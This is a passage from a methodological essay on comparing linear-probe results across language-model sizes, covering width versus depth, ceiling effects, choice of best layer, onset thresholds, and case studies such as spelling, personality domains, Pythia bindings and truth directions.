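| Later layers of larger models make a cue easier to read | Similar | Grows | Disappears |

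A gain that grows with model size therefore doesn't establish emergence unless the shortcut fails on the test set. A constant gain doesn't rule out emergence, since the smallest model in a study may already compute the property.

In an invented example, a small model scores 0.81 at layer 0 and 0.82 at its best layer, and a large one scores 0.86 and 0.88. Comparing only the best layers gives a 6-point improvement with size, which splits into two parts:

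$$0.88 - 0.82 = (0.86 - 0.81) + (0.02 - 0.01)$$

Five of the 6 points are already present at layer 0, before any block has run. The larger model may have better embeddings, or its wider vectors may suit the probe. The gain doubles from 1 point to 2, but this change is too small to interpret. Suppose there are 1,000 test examples, and in each model exactly one of the two probes is right on 80 of them. If the two gains are independent, the 95% interval for the increase in the gain runs from about −1.5 to 3.5 points.

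### What else changes with size

A larger model isn't necessarily a deeper one. A standard transformer with $L$ blocks and vectors of width $d$ has roughly

$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

parameters in its blocks, so doubling the width adds more parameters than doubling the depth. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 blocks and differ in width (1,024 and 2,048). Qwen2.5-3B has 36 blocks, and the 7B model has only 28. If a gain grows between those two Qwen models, extra layers can't be the reason. Testing the effect of depth itself would require models with different numbers of blocks but the same width and training data.

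Relative depth can also mislead. If some computation takes two blocks in every model, it finishes at 8% of the depth in a 24-block model and at 3% in a 64-block one. On a plot of relative depth, larger models would then appear to finish sooner, so it helps to report the layer number too.

| What differs | How it distorts the comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Width | The probe has more inputs in larger models | Reduce all models to the same number of dimensions |
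| Number of layers | More layers give more chances of a lucky peak | Probe the same number of evenly spaced layers |
| Tokenizer | One model may split a word that another keeps whole | Compare within a family, and read the whole word |
| Training data and fine-tuning | Larger models may have had more or different training | Use families trained on the same text; follow one model's training checkpoints |
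| Ceiling | Gains shrink as accuracy nears 100% | Use harder examples, log-odds or loss |
| Choice of best layer | Choosing on the test data inflates the peak | Choose on held-out data, or fix the layer in advance |

Width matters most when there are few examples. Alain and Bengio suggested using a fixed random subset of the features when a probe has too many. The number of dimensions can strongly affect a result. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe by predicting a speech model's activations from features such as word vectors. Cutting the word vectors to 25 dimensions reduced their contribution to 57% of its original value on average, and cutting them to 10 reduced it to 29%.

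The usual way to match dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which activations vary most. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) used PCA for this purpose with probes that detect deception in four instruction-tuned models.

| Dimensions kept | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
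| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

The AUROC ranking of the models changes with the number of dimensions, so a matched comparison should report results for several numbers of dimensions. A low score with one or three dimensions means that the property accounts for little of the variation in the model's activations, but the model may still encode it. Using the gain over layer 0 partly corrects for differences in width, because both probes in a model have the same number of inputs, but a wider model's extra inputs may not help both layers equally.

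A ceiling on accuracy can create a spurious trend across model sizes. *Character Information in Language Models* compared a probe's accuracy at reading a word's last letter with the model's own accuracy at giving that letter. The gap fell from 0.424 in the smallest models to 0.013 in the largest, and its correlation with log size was −0.81. But the probe's accuracy was 0.99 to 1.00 in the largest models. When the gap was measured in log-odds, which don't compress differences near 100%, the correlation was −0.31 and not significant.

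### Letters that a model stores and letters it is asked for

The same paper comes closest to running the full test, with 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A word's spelling never changes, so a model can store it with the word, just as it can store the latitude of Paris with the city's name. The paper probes the word's own tokens in a statement that doesn't require its spelling, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." It also probes the final token of a prompt that does, such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". Scores measure accuracy above a floor, which is the accuracy of the best prediction from simple facts like the word's length and the set of letters in it.

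At the word's own tokens, probes beat the floor in all 16 models. Layer 0 already had 73% of the signal above the floor for the last letter and 82% for the word's most frequent letter. The paper finds no reliable growth in this stored signal with model size. The signal's correlation with log model size was 0.47 for the last letter ($p = 0.066$) and −0.05 for the most frequent letter. The estimate for the last letter is too uncertain to count as evidence of no growth.

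At the end of the question, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.72. To isolate the effect of asking, the paper subtracted the score at the end of the neutral sentence from the score at the end of the question. The difference grew with size in all four tasks that depended most on the question. It still grew when the probes could use only the second half of the network, but not when they could use only the first quarter. In that first quarter, accuracy on the last letter had a bump that averaged 0.75 and didn't vary with size, perhaps because attention copies the spelling from the word to the token beside it.

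In Qwen3-0.6B, a linear probe scored lower at the end of the question (0.257 above the floor) than at the word (0.307). In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it scored higher at the end of the question (0.434) than at the word (0.344). The late signal in large models therefore includes more than a linear probe can read at the word. About 70% of the question's effect on the last letter depended on asking for that letter, and asking a different spelling question produced only 8% of the effect.

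I think this is good evidence that something a probe can read appears in the late layers and grows with model size. It is less clear whether those layers compute the letter, combine spelling information from several tokens, or put stored information into a form that suits a linear probe. The paper reports no interventions on the networks, so its results can't distinguish these possibilities.

Its counting tasks show how easily a shortcut can affect such a comparison. When the question was how often a letter occurs in a word, probes beat the floor in only 2 of 16 models, because long words tended to have high counts. Even after the researchers matched word lengths, the letter in the question predicted the count 46% of the time, because about half of the questions with an answer of three asked about "e". Once they removed these cues, probes beat the floor in 14 of 16 models when the prompt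 included three worked examples, but the effect of the question no longer grew significantly with model size.

### Personality domains with the same profile at every size

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found nearly identical layer profiles in smaller and larger models. They used the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of the "Big Five" domains, such as extraversion. A linear probe predicted each statement's domain from its final token in seven models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose sharply in the early layers and levelled off from a relative depth of about 0.2.

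Harada and Hamada contrast this result with geographic coordinates, which probes decode more accurately from larger models. They suggest that personality domains depend on common vocabulary and evaluative language, which small models learn well. This explanation is close to a shortcut, and a probe on averaged embeddings would show how much of the plateau the shortcut explains.

The probes were tested by leaving out one statement at a time and training on the other 59, which also makes word cues especially useful. The questionnaire divides its domains into 15 narrower facets, with four statements per facet on average, so the training data usually contained about three statements on the same narrow topic as the one left out. Leaving out a whole facet at a time would be a harder test. With 60 statements, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 points, so differences of several points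 between model sizes could easily go unnoticed.

Later layers can still process domain information while probing accuracy stays flat. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that responded most selectively to one domain were concentrated in layers 6–11 and 16–19. Forcing such neurons to extreme values changed the probe's prediction to the intended domain more than 80% of the time for some domains, but changed the model's own answers less reliably.

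### Bindings that appear only in larger Pythia models

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested a property that the embeddings can't contain. Each prompt randomly assigns six tasks to six names, adds some distracting text, and ends with "The task for [name] is:". Word counts can identify the six listed tasks but not which one belongs to the name, so a static baseline can do no better than one in six (0.167). Any accuracy above that is gain over the input. This is also grounding in Ma's sense, since the model has to link a name to something in the context.

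The probes read the last token at a fixed middle layer, at checkpoints throughout training. The trend is the rank correlation between accuracy and training step.

| Model | Blocks | Width | Trend during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | −0.24 | Near 0.167 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.47 | Near 0.167 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.89 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
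| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |

The trends in the two smallest models aren't significant. The gain appears between 410 million and 1 billion parameters and then hardly changes, so it looks more like a threshold than steady growth. The number of blocks can't explain the threshold, because the 1B model has fewer blocks than the 410M model.

Width is a more plausible cause, but a wide probe alone isn't enough to read the binding. Pythia-1.4B has the same width throughout training, yet its probing accuracy rises from one checkpoint to the next. The model has to learn the binding, and extra width may make that possible.

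These scores depend considerably on the choice of layer. At the end of training, a probe on the final layer of Pythia-1.4B reached only 2.3 times the baseline, or about 0.38, while a probe on the best layer scored 0.317 higher. A separate implementation, which chose its layer once on other data, reached 0.972. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded an older plot because it had chosen the best layer by test accuracy. A fixed middle layer avoids that bias but might miss a binding that a small model represents in another layer. Since the main comparison uses one layer per model, it provides evidence that the binding emerges with size and training, but little evidence about the depth at which it emerges.

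The order was different in the OLMo-2 family, where the 1B model ended at 2.33 times the baseline and the 13B model at 1.58 times. The release doesn't include the code that produced those probes, so others can't check how the layers were chosen.

### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark (2023) made an influential earlier comparison of model sizes in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple true and false statements and plotted the activations at the closing punctuation along their two directions of greatest variation. One dataset had statements of the form "$x$ is larger than $y$" and another had "$x$ is smaller than $y$".

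In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false within both the "larger" and "smaller" datasets, but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on "larger" would tend to get "smaller" wrong. This could happen if the model represents whether the first number is bigger, which makes "larger" statements true and "smaller" statements false. In the 70B model, one direction separated true from false in both datasets. Using both datasets prevents a probe from succeeding just by detecting which number is bigger, much as adding negated sentences removed a shortcut in Leung's experiment.

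Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further up and lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the model was only separating likely from unlikely text. In the 70B model, the correlation between truth and text probability was 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones, so a probe based only on probability would fail on one of the two sets.

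They concluded that larger models represent more abstract features, possibly including "truth". The plots are weaker evidence about what small models lack, because PCA finds the directions with the most variation, and the 7B model could represent truth along a direction with less. Comparing three model sizes from one family also can't separate the effects of width and depth.

A truth direction may not require many layers. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) produced one in a single-layer transformer. Their training data placed true statements near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so the truth of earlier text helped predict what followed. In this simple setting, the network first memorised individual facts, and it separated true statements from false ones only after much more training, with no added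 layers.

### A small model as a prompt-only baseline

A small model can also serve as the baseline for a large one, as in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. The unusual response in that paper was a clarifying question, which Llama-3.3-70B had given to 42 of 100 requests. The probe's balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866 on the 70B model and 0.72 on Llama-3.2-1B, where it presumably detected ambiguity in the requests.

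The 1B model is a stricter baseline than the 70B model's own layer 0, where the score of 0.63 was not significantly better than with shuffled labels. The 70B model's score is 24 points above its layer 0 score but only about 15 points above the 1B model's. With 100 requests, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the models is 3 to 26 points, treating the two scores as independent. The comparison may slightly favour the 70B model because the paper reports that model's highest score among the probed layers, but the 1B model's score at its deepest probed layer.

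A better control might be another model of about 70 billion parameters that rarely asks clarifying questions. It would process the prompts in similar detail, which would remove the main objection to the 1B baseline.

The interventions give stronger evidence that the signal is more than a trace of the prompt. They used the difference between the average activations for each type of response as a direction. Removing this direction from every layer cut clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 requests in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23.

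### Why the best layer is a poor marker

Studies of model size often rely on the position of the best layer, which is easy to report. Manek found that it moved from late to early with size in most Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models. Two studies of factual errors reached conflicting results. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 models, and found that the best layer moved earlier as models grew. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict hallucinations (here, wrong answers) in seven models, but found that two of the three smallest models peaked earliest.

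| Model size | Relative depth of best layer, Cho and colleagues | Relative depth of best layer, Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | GPT-2 Small 100%, Medium 100%, Large 100% | GPT-2 Small 9%, Pythia-160M 45%, Pythia-410M 0% |
| 1B to 3B | Llama-3.2-1B 56%, Qwen2-1.5B 61%, Gemma-2-2B 62%, Llama-3.2-3B 46% | Pythia-1.4B 47%, GPT-2 XL 59% |
| 7B to 14B | Qwen2-7B 75%, Mistral-7B 75%, Llama-3.1-8B 53%, Qwen2.5-14B 69% | Pythia-6.9B 25%, Qwen2.5-7B 85% |

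GPT-2 Small appears in both columns, with its best layer at opposite ends of the network. Cho and colleagues supplied the answer and read the activations at its last token, so their probe classified an answer the model had just processed. Roy and colleagues read the activations before the model had begun to answer, and their AUC for GPT-2 Small was only 0.619, compared with 0.80 in the other study. When a curve barely rises above chance, noise largely determines which layer scores highest.

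The trend that Cho and colleagues report depends entirely on the GPT-2 models. Without them, the average best depth is 56% for models of 1B to 3B and 68% for models of 7B to 14B, so the best depth is, if anything, later in larger models. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that every model below 1B in their study is a base model and every larger one is instruction-tuned, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of fine-tuning.

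Roy and colleagues suspect that the 0% result for Pythia-410M may come from a fault in how they extracted the activations. If all the prompts end in the same token, the fault could be in the layer numbering, because a probe on Pythia's true layer 0 would perform at chance. In that case, the early peak would mean only that one block was enough to bring some cue to the last token.

### Measuring where a signal begins

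Onset, the first layer where a probe does clearly better than chance, is closer to what people mean by emergence than the best layer. Measured onset depends heavily on how many layers researchers probe. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured onset in five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the question by whether the answers varied in meaning more than the median. Probes predicted this label from the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

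The preregistered predictions were that the signal would begin earlier for factual recall than for mathematical reasoning, and earlier in larger models than in smaller ones. The plan was to probe at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each model's depth and to define onset as the first of these points with an AUROC of at least 0.65.

| | Preregistered run | Follow-up run |
|---|---|---|
| Depths probed | 5 | 21 |
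| Requirement for onset | 0.65 at one depth | 0.65 at two depths in a row |
| Combinations of model and question set | 22 | 24 |
| Reasoning onset minus recall onset | 13.6 points | 21.3 points |
| 95% interval | 2.3 to 27.3 | 9.7 to 33.1 |
| One-sided permutation $p$ | 0.052 | 0.004 |

The preregistered result met its criterion, because the interval excluded zero, but it was fragile. The onsets took only three values (25%, 50% and 75%), and dropping the two combinations with an onset of 75% reduced the difference to 6.1 points. In the follow-up, all eleven recall onsets were at 5% or 15% of the depth. With a grid that had no points between 0% and 25%, they would all be recorded as 25%.

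The follow-up is more precise but is weaker confirmation, because Ghosh and colleagues designed it after seeing the first results. Much of the gap also came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where onsets ranged from 30% to 60%. Without GSM8K, the gap was 12.6 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 25.8. The harder problems from another maths benchmark had onsets of only 5% to 15%, which Ghosh and colleagues can't explain.

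The early recall onsets are also weak evidence that the network has computed anything. In nine of the eleven cases, the probe at the onset layer did no better than a TF-IDF classifier given only the question. Some questions evidently contain words that predict inconsistent answers, and the first blocks may only have copied those words.

A fixed threshold can also make onset look earlier when probes reach a higher peak AUROC. For example, if AUROC rose steadily through the whole network, from 0.5 to 0.8 in a small model and from 0.5 to 0.9 in a large one, the small model would cross 0.65 at 50% of its depth and the large one at 37.5%. Defining onset as the point where a curve has made half of its total rise would give 50% for both. Average peak AUROC was 0.88 for recall and 0.79 for reasoning, so some of the difference in onset between them may reflect this difference in peak AUROC.

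Ghosh and colleagues didn't find that the signal begins earlier in larger models. The correlation between onset and size was −0.22, with an interval from −0.56 to 0.21, so a moderate effect in the predicted direction is still possible. *Character Information in Language Models* examined a related measure, the depth at which accuracy at the end of the question overtakes accuracy at the word itself. For the most frequent letter, with three worked examples in the prompt, the median was 0.77 of the model's depth in the eight smaller models and 0.59 in the eight larger ones. The other three combinations of task and prompt showed shifts in the same direction, but these weren't significant. With twelve layers per model, the measurement couldn't resolve differences smaller than about 0.08, and the paper doesn't treat the shift as a finding.
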